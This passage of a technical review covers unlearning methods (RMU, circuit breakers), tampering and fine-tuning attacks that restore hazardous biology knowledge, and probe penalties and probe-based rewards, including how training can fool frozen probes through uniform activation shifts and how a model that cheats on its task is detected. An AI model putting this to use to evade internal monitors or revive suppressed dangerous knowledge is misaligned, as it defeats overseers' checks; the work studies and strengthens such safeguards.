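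For Zephyr-7B, the main model in the experiments, the loss acts on layer 7 and training updates only layers 5 to 7. Li and colleagues searched over the layer, the length of training and the weight α. They chose α = 1,200 and c = 6.5 for Zephyr, and α = 350 and c = 300 for the larger Yi-34B.

These weights are hard to interpret without the target lengths. If the original activation is short compared with the target, the forget loss starts with a gradient of length about 2c on each hazardous activation. Once an ordinary activation has drifted by a distance d, the retention term pulls it back with a gradient of length 2αd. The two gradients have equal length when d = c/α, which is about 0.005 for Zephyr and 0.86 for Yi-34B. This comparison is rough because activations also differ in size between models.

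Li and colleagues reported these results for Zephyr:

| Test | Before | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 63.7% | 31.2% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 44.0% | 28.2% |
| MMLU | 58.1% | 57.1% |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 7.33 | 7.10 |

Guessing would score 25% on the first three tests. Three older unlearning methods lowered the biology score less and reduced the MMLU score by 7 to 17 points.

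Li and colleagues also trained linear probes on the altered models, and these did only slightly better than chance at picking the right answers. They concluded that RMU "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially". But when they applied an earlier version of the method to a model and then fine-tuned it on cybersecurity text, its score on the cybersecurity questions recovered. They considered preventing this outside the method's purpose, since a company that keeps its weights private can apply RMU as the last step before releasing a model to users.

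### How circuit breakers work

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, start from a weakness of refusal training. A model that has learned to refuse can still produce harmful text once someone gets it past the refusal. Their method, which they call representation rerouting, disrupts the activations that accompany the harmful text itself:

L = c_s·max(0, cos(h, h₀)) + c_r·‖h − h₀‖

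The distance term applies to ordinary text and the cosine term to harmful text, where it reaches zero when the new activation is perpendicular to the original. Without the max, training would continue until the activation pointed the opposite way, and flipping an activation's sign preserves all its information.

The two weights change during training. At step t of T, c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = α·t/2T. For Llama-3-8B, Zou and colleagues used α = 10 and 150 steps:

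| Step | Weight on rerouting | Weight on retention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.97 | 0.03 |
| 75 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 150 | 5 | 5 |

The retention term is zero at the start, when the model and its frozen copy are identical. Its weight increases as the rerouting begins to disturb ordinary text. α multiplies both terms, so it doesn't affect the balance between them, and under Adam it would have almost no effect at all. The distance is not squared, so the pull on a displaced activation is equally strong at any distance, whereas the pull from RMU's retention term weakens as the distance shrinks.

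The loss acts on layers 10 and 20 of Llama's 32, and training adjusts small matrices added to the layers up to 20. Llama already refuses most harmful requests, so Zou and colleagues removed the requests from their training examples and kept only the harmful answers. The ordinary text included everyday conversations, proper refusals, and a set of prompts for testing whether a model refuses too readily.

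Circuit breakers reduced Llama-3-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 38.1% to 3.8%, averaged over plain requests and nine kinds of attack. The model's MT-Bench score fell from 8.05 to 8.00, and its average on six tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 68.8 to 68.3. The norm of the activations on harmful text often became much larger, as it does under RMU, although nothing in the loss rewards a larger norm.

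A simpler method, which reads activations without altering them, achieved most of the benefit of circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues trained a small classifier to read the unmodified model's activations and stop the response when it detected harm. Across five of the ten conditions, the classifier cut compliance with harmful requests from 32.6% to 6.8%, while circuit breakers cut it to 3.1% with about the same rate of false alarms. However, none of the attacks in this comparison targeted the classifier.

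### What brief retraining restores

If a model regains its knowledge after very little training, the knowledge was probably in its weights all along. But Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that nobody knows how quickly a model that had truly lost the knowledge would relearn it. The retraining might also teach the model the answers.

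Their solution uses facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events. They apply the unlearning method to all the facts, retrain the model on four fifths of them, and test it on the rest. Any recovery on the remaining fifth must then come from information still in the weights. To check this reasoning, they took a set of invented birthdays that a model had never seen, retrained it on some, and tested it on the others. It scored at most 31%, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing.

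Deeb and Roger tested RMU and two other methods on Llama 3 8B, using facts the model had learned in pretraining. After retraining, the models reached at least 88% of the accuracy of an original model retrained in the same way. This ratio slightly overstates recovery because it includes correct guesses. If the original scored 70%, a model that knew nothing would still score 25% by guessing, which is a ratio of 36%. A ratio of 88% would then mean that about 81% of the accuracy above chance had returned.

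Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, applied both methods to the same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to suppress hazardous biology. They then tried to recover it, either through prompts alone or by tampering with the model's weights or activations:

| Measure | Original | RMU | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 70% | 26% | 26% |
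| After the most effective prompt attack | 75% | 34% | 28% |
| After the most effective tampering | 71% | 57% | 66% |
| MMLU | 64% | 59% | 61% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.8 | 6.8 | 7.6 |

Tampering reversed about 70% of the drop from RMU and 91% of the drop from circuit breakers. Fine-tuning was especially effective. It needed 16 steps or fewer to undo every method that had kept the model useful, and a model could hardly learn the subject from scratch in so few steps.

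These percentages probably overstate how much knowledge returned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. A model scoring 26% could therefore gain 20 points just by recovering its ability to take tests. But such test-taking tricks are unlikely to explain all of the recovery, because the scores reached 57% and 66%.

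O'Brien and colleagues also provide the comparison that Deeb and Roger said was missing. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. They then fine-tuned these filtered models, and others with circuit breakers, on ordinary encyclopedia articles. In testing, they left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The circuit breakers quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change. Since the articles were unrelated to the hazardous biology, the fine-tuning must have restored access to knowledge that the models with circuit breakers still had.

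Both methods satisfy their losses only superficially if the aim is to remove knowledge. They work much better for controlling a model's output to users who can't alter the model. In Che and colleagues' experiment, prompt attacks raised the score by 8 points for RMU and by 2 for circuit breakers.

Studies from 2026 disagree about whether RMU erases knowledge even in this weaker sense. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as erased if no prompt brings it back, even if retraining might. By that standard, it classifies RMU as erasure and circuit breaking as concealment. But *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested five methods, including RMU, and found that supposedly forgotten facts could be recovered through questions alone. In most models, questions that required several steps of reasoning recovered more than direct ones. A forum post, *probing knowledge recovery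 in unlearned models*, reports that changing an RMU model's activations, without retraining, substantially raised its biology score and left its MMLU score flat.

That linear probes failed in the original RMU experiments is therefore weak evidence that RMU removed the knowledge. As Deeb and Roger note, a linear probe can find information in the activations but may miss information in the weights. RMU scrambles the same activations that the probe reads.

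### What the retention term protects and what it prevents

The retention term affects which changes training can make. Suppose the activations on hazardous text start at a distance D from their target and move towards it by x. The same change to the parameters also moves the activations on ordinary text, by s·x. The combined loss is (D − x)² + α·s²x², which is lowest at

x = D/(1 + α·s²)

With Zephyr's weight of α = 1,200, the outcome depends almost entirely on s, the degree to which the change spills over onto ordinary text:

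| Spillover s | Distance covered, x/D |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 8% |
| 0.01 | 89% |

The term protects capability by limiting training to changes that barely affect how the network processes ordinary text. Overwriting knowledge is unlikely to be such a change, because the parameters that store facts about dangerous viruses probably also help with harmless biology and with language in general. The network can interfere less with ordinary text by learning to detect hazardous text and disrupt the activations only when it appears. The knowledge then stays in the parameters, and retraining only has to switch off the disruption. This would explain why retraining on some facts restores others, and why even retraining on harmless text can restore knowledge.

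Deeb and Roger tried RMU with the weight on its retention term, α, set as low as zero. Even when the unlearning was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the knowledge they wanted to keep to 25%, retraining still recovered most of the accuracy on the forgotten facts. They conclude that the need to preserve other abilities is not what stops these methods from removing information.

A likely reason is that a network could satisfy the forget loss without deleting anything. With α = 0, it could do so by adding the same long vector to every activation, which would ruin the model. RMU also leaves 29 of Zephyr's 32 layers unchanged, so it can't have erased whatever those layers store.

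The rerouting loss has a similar gap. Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and training rotates it to (−4, 3). The dot product is −12 + 12 = 0, so the loss is zero, but the rotation loses no information. Later layers can't use the rotated activation at first, though a little training might change that. Real activations may not change this neatly, but the loss doesn't prevent it.

Methods that don't act on activations also show a trade-off between removing knowledge thoroughly and retaining other knowledge. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compared losses on a model's outputs with direct edits to its weights. The output losses suppressed little beyond the phrasings used in training, and 77 to 87% of the resulting models still answered correctly when the questions were reworded. The weight edits suppressed the facts across phrasings but damaged knowledge that the models were supposed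 to keep.

### Damage to harmless abilities

Zephyr's overall MMLU score dropped only slightly, but its losses were larger in subjects close to the hazardous ones. Accuracy fell sharply on virology and computer security, though it held up in college biology and college computer science. Li and colleagues also found losses in related subjects when they used RMU to remove other topics. Removing law lowered accuracy from 56.7% to 27.8% on law questions, but also from 71.3% to 37.0% on jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep. Removing economics did less harm to econometrics, where accuracy fell only from 45.6% to 41.2%.

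RMU damages knowledge of neighboring subjects partly because of the ordinary text used in its retention term. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and computing texts for this term, but RMU worked better with general Wikipedia articles, because text too close to the hazardous material taught the model some of that material again. A designer therefore has to choose between protecting neighboring subjects and removing hazardous knowledge more thoroughly.

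The main side effect of circuit breakers in the original tests was that models refused more harmless requests. Zou and colleagues tested 500 such requests, taken from real conversations with a chatbot. Llama-3-8B refused 2.2% of them before circuit-breaker training and 6.2% after it. Mistral-7B's refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4%, while a version trained against one particular attack refused 10.6%. The circuit-breaker figures include incoherent responses as well as explicit refusals.

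### Improved variants and filtered training data

One response has been to improve the losses. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that RMU disturbs all features of an activation alike, even though hazardous and harmless knowledge overlap in the activation. It proposes disturbing only selected features. This addresses the damage to knowledge of related subjects more directly than it addresses retraining.

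Other variants are meant to make the change harder to undo, but they had little success in Che and colleagues' comparison. When the researchers combined RMU with latent adversarial training, in which an adversary perturbs the model's activations during training, the biology score was 32% before tampering and 64% after, both worse than for plain RMU. TAR, which trains the model against simulated tampering, held the score to 36% after tampering but left the model barely fluent, with an MT-Bench score of 1.2 out of 10.

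The alternative is to keep the knowledge out of the model during pretraining. Deeb and Roger had called this impractical because it requires filtering an enormous dataset and repeating pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues showed that the filtering itself takes less than 1% of the computation needed for training. They searched every document for terms related to biological threats, and in one version of the pipeline a small classifier reviewed the documents that contained them. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of documents, and the team saw no loss of ability outside biology.

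The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times as much as the other safeguards could resist, although they eventually learned some of the material. A developer with a finished model would have to train a new one to use filtering.

Filtering also leaves a model able to use hazardous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Circuit breakers do not share this weakness. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding them to a filtered model largely prevented such use and made the model more resistant to several other attacks. No combination of defenses they tested withstood fine-tuning and hazardous information in the prompt at the same time.

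According to *DETER* (2026), Rathi and Radford later found that filtering out individual tokens instead of whole documents preserves more harmless knowledge for the same amount of forgetting, and that this advantage grows with model size. *DETER* itself explores suppressing a subject during pretraining. It uses the text that a filter would discard and aims to make the finished model harder to fine-tune on that subject.

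## Adding a probe's score to the training loss

RMU and circuit breakers require training text that someone has already sorted into dangerous and ordinary. With a probe penalty, researchers do the sorting once, when they train the probe. They then freeze the probe and apply it to whatever the model processes during training:

L = L_task + λ·p_probe(h)

Here the probe uses the activation h to compute p_probe(h), the probability of an unwanted property such as toxicity. The gradient passes through the probe into the model.

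### What the penalty pushes on

For a linear probe with direction w, the score is z = w·h + b and the probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The gradient of the penalty with respect to the activation is

λ·p(1 − p)·w

The penalty therefore pushes the activation along a single line. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so an example that the probe scores as clearly toxic gets about a twenty-fifth of the push that an uncertain one gets. Libon and colleagues avoid this by using max(0, 1 + z) as their loss, which pushes equally hard on every score above −1 and not at all on scores below it.

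Training can lower both versions of the loss without making the probe any worse at separating harmful from harmless text. Suppose harmful text has a score of 2 and harmless text a score of −2. If training adds the same vector to every activation and this lowers every score by 3, the harmful text ends up at −1 and the harmless text at −5. The probability penalty on the harmful text falls from 0.88 to 0.27, and Libon and colleagues' loss falls from 3 to 0. But the probe's ranking and AUC don't change, and later layers can learn to subtract the added vector.

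Libon and colleagues saw this in their runs with frozen probes. The average scores of harmful and harmless text fell together until the harmful text was on the safe side of the probe's boundary, but the two kinds of text remained easy to separate. This explains how the probe loss could reach zero while the models kept giving harmful answers.

### Training, held-out and retrained probes

Researchers use three kinds of probe to see how a penalty has changed the activations. The training probe is the one whose score is added to the loss. A held-out probe is fitted to the original model's activations on other examples and never enters the loss. A retrained probe is fitted from scratch to the finished model's activations. The table shows how to interpret their AUCs.

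| Training probe | Held-out probes | Retrained probes | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The property is still readable along much the same direction |
| Low | High | High | The activations changed mainly along the penalized direction |
| Low | Low | High | The property is still readable, but along a new direction |
| Low | Low | Low | Linear probes can no longer read the property at this layer |

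No row shows whether the model's behavior changed. The first row could mean that the task loss outweighed the penalty, that there was a uniform shift like the one above, or that training succeeded and the model produces less toxicity while still recognizing it.

The retrained probe matters most when the aim is to remove information. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to judge the sentiment of tweets while hiding the race of each tweet's author from a second classifier, which kept learning throughout. That classifier ended at 49.0% accuracy, where chance is 50%, but a fresh classifier of the same design, trained on the same data, reached 56.0%. On another task, a fresh classifier reached 63.1%.

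The information may still be present even in the case described in the last row of the table. Fel and colleagues used LEACE, a method that gives two classes the same average activation, to try to remove information about the backgrounds in their bird pictures. At the edited layer, the original probe had an AUC of 0.44 and a retrained linear probe had 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could detect the background again.

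A fall in the training probe's AUC should also be compared with a run at λ = 0, because ordinary training can rotate the probe's direction too. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a finding by Nabi that a common reinforcement learning method rotated a probe's direction, but a refitted probe stayed accurate.

### The toxicity experiment

Wehner and Fritz chose a version of Gemma-3-1B without alignment training, because the instruction-tuned version rarely gave toxic responses. They fitted each probe to 500 of the model's own responses to toxic comments, using a separate text classifier to label the responses. They then tried two kinds of training. The first was supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 toxic comments with the penalty above. The second was preference training, which uses the probe only to choose between responses.

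| Training | Toxicity rate | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 0.38 | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, 1 probe | 0.35 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, 10 probes | 0.35 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| Preferences, text classifier | 0.11 | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences, 1 probe | 0.14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
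| Preferences, 10 probes | 0.15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The standard error of a rate p measured on n prompts is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 prompts, that is 0.049 for a rate of 0.38 and 0.048 for a rate of 0.35. If we treat the two samples as independent, the difference between the rates has a standard error of 0.068, more than twice the observed gap of 0.03. So the experiment provides no evidence that the penalty reduced toxicity.

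If both runs used the same prompts, comparing them prompt by prompt would be more sensitive, but still not sensitive enough to show a difference. In the best case for the penalty, three responses went from toxic to harmless and none went the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. Wehner and Fritz would have needed about 4,000 prompts per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.03 with independent samples. More prompts would still not show how much the result varies between training runs.

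The experiment can support larger claims. The rise from 0.22 to 0.38 after ordinary fine-tuning is probably real, since it is about 2.5 standard errors.

Wehner and Fritz also varied λ with ten probes, combining the probes in three different ways. The toxicity rate, averaged over the three methods, was 0.37 at λ = 1, 100 and 1,000, and 0.39 at λ = 10. With λ = 0 it was 0.40, compared with 0.38 for the same condition in the main experiment. The method that switched between the probes in a fixed order averaged 0.35 and became their default. But the 12 individual results range from 0.32 to 0.42, a spread no wider than sampling error alone would produce.

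The flat response makes it unlikely that the task objective overrode the penalty. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered perplexity on the toxic comments from about 39 to 33.3, an improvement of 0.16 nats per token. At λ = 1,000, lowering the probe's probability from 0.9 to 0.1 would reduce the loss by 800 nats. The task objective could hardly have outweighed that unless the probability was so close to 1 that the penalty had almost no gradient. Wehner and Fritz don't report the value of the penalty, but the model most likely satisfied it superficially.

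The design made a uniform shift in probe scores especially easy, because every training text was toxic and nothing in the loss kept the scores of harmless text where they were. The penalty also applied to activations on comments in the training data, whereas the probe had been trained on the model's own responses. At λ = 1, the penalty reduced capability little, raising perplexity on the training distribution by only 0.5%.

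The AUCs fit this account. The training probe's AUC fell by 0.032 and the held-out probes' by 0.010, while the retrained probes' rose by 0.015. This looks like a weak form of the second pattern in the table of probes, but the differences are small enough to be noise. The held-out probes are also not fully independent of the training probe. The average cosine between the directions of different probes was 0.25, which Wehner and Fritz describe as low, but random directions in a thousand-dimensional space would typically have a cosine of about 0.03.

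### Why preference training kept toxicity detectable

In the preference experiment, the original model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 prompts. Wehner and Fritz labeled the response with the lowest probe score "chosen" and the one with the highest score "rejected". They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), whose loss for each pair is

−log σ(β·[log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))])

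Here σ is the function that turns a score into a probability, π is the trained model's probability for a response, π₀ is the original model's, and β is a constant. Training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one.

Toxicity fell from 0.23 to 0.14 with one probe, 0.15 with ten and 0.11 with the text classifier as judge. The drop was 2.3 standard errors with the classifier and about 1.5 with either probe setup. The classifier's result differs from the probe results by only three or four responses, too few to show that either kind of judge is better. The classifier also had an advantage because it graded the final test.

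Surprisingly, toxicity stayed easier to detect after training on the probes' choices than after training on the classifier's. Wehner and Fritz suggest this is because the preference objective has to distinguish chosen from rejected responses by their probe scores, which rewards the model for keeping the features the probes use. When the text classifier makes the choices, they say, the model "never sees the representations underlying classifier judgments".

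The DPO formula does not support this explanation, because it contains no activation or probe score. The probes ranked the texts before training started, and the model then trained only on pairs of texts, as it did with the classifier. A weaker version of the explanation could still be true. The probe's choices depend on a feature that is already easy to read at layer 20, so the model may be able to learn them using that feature, while the classifier's choices may require others. One could test this by training only on pairs that the probe and the classifier rank the same way. If it is true, the difference in detectability should disappear.

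Part of the result has a simpler explanation. Fel and colleagues found that a probe fitted before training stays largely reliable if no gradient passes through its score. DPO doesn't pass a gradient through the score, which would explain why the training probes kept AUCs of 0.977 and 0.987, but not why the classifier run did worse.

The low AUC of 0.770 in the classifier run may be due more to how the retrained probes were fitted than to the model. The held-out probes, which are also linear, reached 0.866 on the same model, so a properly fitted new probe would probably have done at least as well. Only 11% of the model's responses were still toxic after training, so if Wehner and Fritz again used 500 responses for fitting, each new probe had about 55 toxic examples, compared with about 115 before training.

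Sampling error could account for much of the rest. If the AUCs were computed on the same 100 test responses, 11 of which were toxic, the standard error of 0.770 is about 0.09. The gap would then be about 1.6 standard errors to the one-probe run and about 2.5 to the ten-probe run. The result is worth repeating with more runs, but it does not yet show that preference training protects probes.

### An earlier use against sycophancy

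*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) used a probe to help choose among a language model's responses, without training the language model. Wehner and Fritz nevertheless cite it as evidence that penalizing a probe during training can reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Papadatos and Freedman fitted the probe to the activations of a reward model, a separate network that scores responses. They subtracted λ times the probe's sycophancy score S from the reward R, had a language model write up to 32 responses to each prompt, and kept the one with the highest R − λS.

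They set λ so that the penalty's standard deviation across responses to the same prompt was 0.75 times the reward's. For example, if R has a standard deviation of 1 and S has one of 2, λ is 0.375. This accounts for differences in units, much as the gradient norm ratio does in training.

To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked for feedback on 300 poems and compared its tone depending on whether the user claimed to like the poem. With the ordinary reward, choosing from more responses made the feedback more sycophantic, but adding the penalty reversed this effect. With a second reward model, choosing from more responses reduced sycophancy even without the penalty, and the penalty strengthened the reduction. This is a mild test of a probe, because choosing among a model's normal responses can select ones the probe misjudges but, unlike gradient descent, can't change the language model or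 the probe's inputs to produce new mistakes.

### Penalties that did change behavior

Several studies from 2026 report better results with penalties that a uniform shift cannot lower for long. For example, Libon and colleagues refitted the probe on the same labeled texts after each training step. In the earlier example, where a shift moved harmful text to −1 and harmless text to −5, a refitted probe would put its boundary at −3. The harmful text would score 2 again, so the shift would no longer reduce the penalty.

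The experiments used Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B whose tendency to refuse had already been removed. Training used a KL penalty instead of a task loss, to keep the models close to the originals on ordinary text. The table shows how harmful the models' answers to 40 new requests were, on a scale from 0 to 1, after training with a single linear probe.

| Probe during training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
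|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Updated after every step | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Fitted from scratch after every step | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The direction of the refitted probes turned by up to about 90° during training. Fresh probes fitted to the six trained models had AUCs between 0.87 and 0.90, close to the original 0.88 and 0.89. A retrained probe's AUC would therefore have been nearly the same for the frozen runs and the successful ones, even though their behavior was very different.

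The models became less harmful, but they explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. Sometimes they reinterpreted the request. Llama, for example, gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" when asked how to make a bomb. A large share of the answers, especially from Mistral, was broken text. The improvement was also fragile. After fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations, the harmfulness of the Llama model trained with fresh probes rose from 0.08 to 0.91, while the standard Llama model, which has ordinary safety training, stayed at about 0.12.

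Libon and colleagues also used 100 prompts to measure honesty on MASK, so the rise from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single probe is about 2.3 standard errors. They chose the best of up to 30 checkpoints using those same prompts, which inflates the gain somewhat. The rise to 0.75 with several probes is about four standard errors and harder to attribute to luck. Even before training, however, the dishonesty probes had an AUC of only 0.73 on MASK, compared with 0.99 on the kind of data used to fit them.

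Another way to rule out a uniform shift is to penalize movement either way. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 harmless reasoning examples, which made both more willing to fulfill harmful requests. To prevent this, they computed the average difference between the original model's activations on refusals and on compliant answers, and penalized the squared movement along that direction. Like LDIFS, this keeps activations near their original values, but only along one direction per layer.

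| Model | Harmful requests fulfilled: original | Fine-tuned | With penalty | Science questions: fine-tuned | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0% | 20.3% | 10.0% | 28.6% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3% | 25.3% | 11.3% | 35.7% | 31.3% |

Both safety gains, measured on 300 harmful prompts, are more than three standard errors. The declines on 448 science questions are at most about 1.4 standard errors, so a small drop in capability is possible but not established. In the larger model, the penalty worked by making the model use extended reasoning less often, which someone fine-tuning a model to reason may not want.

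Zhu and colleagues first applied the penalty to layers 20 to 26 of the smaller model. Movement along the safety direction fell almost to zero in those layers but continued in later ones, and the model remained unsafe. Safety recovered once they extended the penalty to layers 19 to 32.

A third approach compares activations on matched texts, since a shift that affects both equally leaves their difference unchanged. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) tried to make a small language model forget passages it had memorized, such as the opening of a software license. They paired each passage with a paraphrase and penalized the squared difference between the two activations along a probe's direction, refitting the probe every 25 steps. This reduced recall of the passages by 3.25 nats per token, compared with 1.05 for training the model to refuse, and preserved more of the model's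 other abilities. Penalizing the whole difference between the activations, instead of the difference along one direction, produced at most a sixth as much forgetting for the same loss of capability.

This penalty can also overshoot and reverse the direction. When that happened, new probes got almost every label wrong. The information was still there, since flipping the probes' answers would make almost all of them correct, but an auditor who looked only for low accuracy would conclude that it was gone.

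A probe loss can also improve performance on the task. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) trained seven language models to compare numbers, together with a probe that predicted the correct answer from their activations. Ordinary fine-tuning removed over four fifths of the models' errors, and adding the probe's loss with a weight of 0.02 removed over a third of those that remained. Here the auxiliary loss made the activations carry information that the task needed, so the two objectives were unlikely to conflict.

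## Using probe scores as reward, and the dispute over training on internals

A probe's score can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own responses. This reward mainly affects what the model writes, whereas the probe losses in the previous section acted directly on its activations.

### Two terms in the gradient

Let π(y) be the probability that a model with parameters θ writes response y, and let R(y) be the reward for it. Training raises the average reward, J = Σ π(y)·R(y), where the sum runs over all possible responses. Suppose the reward is a task score minus λ·p(y), where p(y) is the probability of harm that a probe reads from the model's activations on y. Both π and p depend on θ, so the product rule gives

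∇J = Σ R(y)·∇π(y) − λ·Σ π(y)·∇p(y)

Because ∇π(y) = π(y)·∇log π(y), the first sum is the average of R(y)·∇log π(y) over the responses the model samples. This is the standard policy gradient, and it changes how often the model writes each response. The second sum changes the score the probe gives to the same text. Ordinary policy-gradient methods omit the second sum because they treat the reward as a constant when computing the gradient. The gradient of a probe loss on fixed training text contains only the second sum.

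If a model writes a harmful response half the time and a harmless one otherwise, and the probe scores them 0.9 and 0.1, the average score is 0.5. The model can lower the average to 0.1 by no longer writing the harmful response, or by computing different activations for it, so that the probe scores it 0.1 while the model writes it as often as before. The first sum pushes the model only toward writing the harmful response less often, and the second only toward changing its activations.

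Using the score as a reward also removes the easiest way to satisfy a frozen probe, which was to lower every score by the same amount. Most methods subtract the average reward of a group of responses before updating the model, so an equal drop in every score leaves the update unchanged. In the example, both scores are 0.4 from the average, and they would still be if both dropped by 0.05.

Some pressure on the activations remains because the same parameters determine both the text and the activations, so each update can change the scores used in the next. As Fel and colleagues put it, blocking the gradient does not freeze the reader. The reward also favors any response with a low score, including one that the probe misjudges. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a July 2026 review of this debate, calls the two kinds of pressure direct and indirect.

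The probe can instead read the activations of a frozen copy of the model as the copy processes the trained model's output. A given text then always gets the same score. The table compares the options.

| Use of the probe | Direct pressure on the text | Direct pressure on activations | Score of a given text can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on fixed text | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reward, with gradient through the probe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
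| Reward, no gradient, probe on the trained model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reward, probe on a frozen copy | Yes | No | No |

Fel and colleagues tried reward with and without the gradient on a model that could earn reward by cheating instead of solving its task. Letting the gradient through suppressed the cheating but substantially degraded the original probe. A new linear probe could still detect cheating.

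### Features as Rewards

The best-documented use of a frozen copy is in *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026). The team, from Goodfire, wanted Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false factual claims, or hallucinations. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, can check such claims by searching the web, but the team estimated that using it as the grader for 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for probes.

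The team first used Gemini to label data for the probes. Gemma wrote about 77,000 long answers to questions on subjects such as medicine and law. Gemini extracted about five million checkable claims from them and found 65% supported, 23% unsupported and the rest impossible to settle. Gemma then tried to repair the unsupported claims, and Gemini graded the attempts. The team trained four probes on these labels. The probes were small attention-based networks, which are more flexible than the linear probes in most of the earlier experiments.

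Each round of reinforcement learning then went as follows:

1. The model in training writes a long answer.
2. A frozen copy of the original model reads it. One probe marks where each factual claim begins and ends, and a second estimates the probability that the claim is false.
3. If the estimate is at least 0.7, a new prompt asks the model to keep, retract or correct the claim. The model makes 32 attempts.
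4. The frozen copy reads each attempt, and a third probe grades corrections while a fourth grades retractions. Each estimates the probability that the attempt resolved the error.
5. Training makes attempts that scored above the average of their group more likely.

The frozen copy also gives a written judgment of whether each attempt is readable and specific. Freezing the copy cannot prevent text that scores well on the probe but is useless to a reader, so an attempt that fails this judgment gets a reward of zero or less, whatever its probe score.

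Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it. Before training, 69% of Gemma's retractions withdrew the right claim, while only 15% of its corrections fixed the error. To keep the model from retracting everything, the team capped the reward for retractions at 0.65 and subtracted a multiplier from it. The multiplier rose whenever retractions exceeded 40% of the total, much like a Lagrange multiplier in constrained optimization.

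### How much the training contributed

The main result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations on 999 test questions. This figure is for the trained model with the probes still running while it answers users. The probes flag doubtful claims, the model writes 32 possible repairs, and the reward probes help select one to insert into the answer before the model continues.

For every 100 false claims the original model makes, the trained model makes 90 on its own. Inserting repairs as it writes lowers this to 55, because later sentences no longer build on earlier mistakes and the model may become more careful. The repairs themselves resolve a net 13 of these, which leaves 42.

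The trained model's own improvement is therefore a modest 10%, though training rewarded only the repairs and not the original answers, so the improvement had to generalize from one to the other. When the repairs are counted as notes on a finished answer instead of being inserted, the reduction is 31%. The untrained model achieves about the same reduction when the probes monitor it and it inserts its own repairs, so roughly half of the headline figure needs no reinforcement learning. Goodfire acknowledges this in its announcement of *Features as Rewards*, which attributes a 24.9% reduction to inserted repairs in the untrained model.

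The probes catch 56% of the 55 false claims and the model resolves 58% of those, which would be about 18. The net figure is only 13 because the model also withdrew or altered true claims that the probes flagged by mistake, which offsets about 5 of those. Most of the successes are retractions, so the false claim stays in the answer, followed by a withdrawal.

Gemini is a weak point in the evaluation because it both labeled the data for the probes and graded the final answers, using the same prompts and tools. If Gemini misjudges a claim, the probes learn the same mistake, training rewards the model for matching it, and the evaluation counts the result as a success. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand, which limits this risk but doesn't remove it.

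The trained model's answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average, compared with 63.6 before training, so the model did not become more accurate by making fewer claims. With inserted repairs, however, the average fell to 59.1. Gemini preferred the trained model's answers in 50.9% of 1,000 pairs, which is no different from chance.

Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks stayed within about a point of the original model's, but MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so that drop is more than three standard errors. The training may have slightly reduced the model's capability, although Prasad and colleagues describe the results as similar across the board. The mathematics results are weak evidence either way, because the team measured the original model at 23.3% on a test where Google reports 83.8%.

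### Did the probes still work?

Two checks suggest that they did. The reward probes are the more important case, since training had favored whatever they scored highly for 360 steps. The team used them to pick the best of 32 repairs, once from the frozen copy's activations and once from the trained model's own. Gemini judged about the same share of repairs successful both times, though the comparison is based on a single training run.

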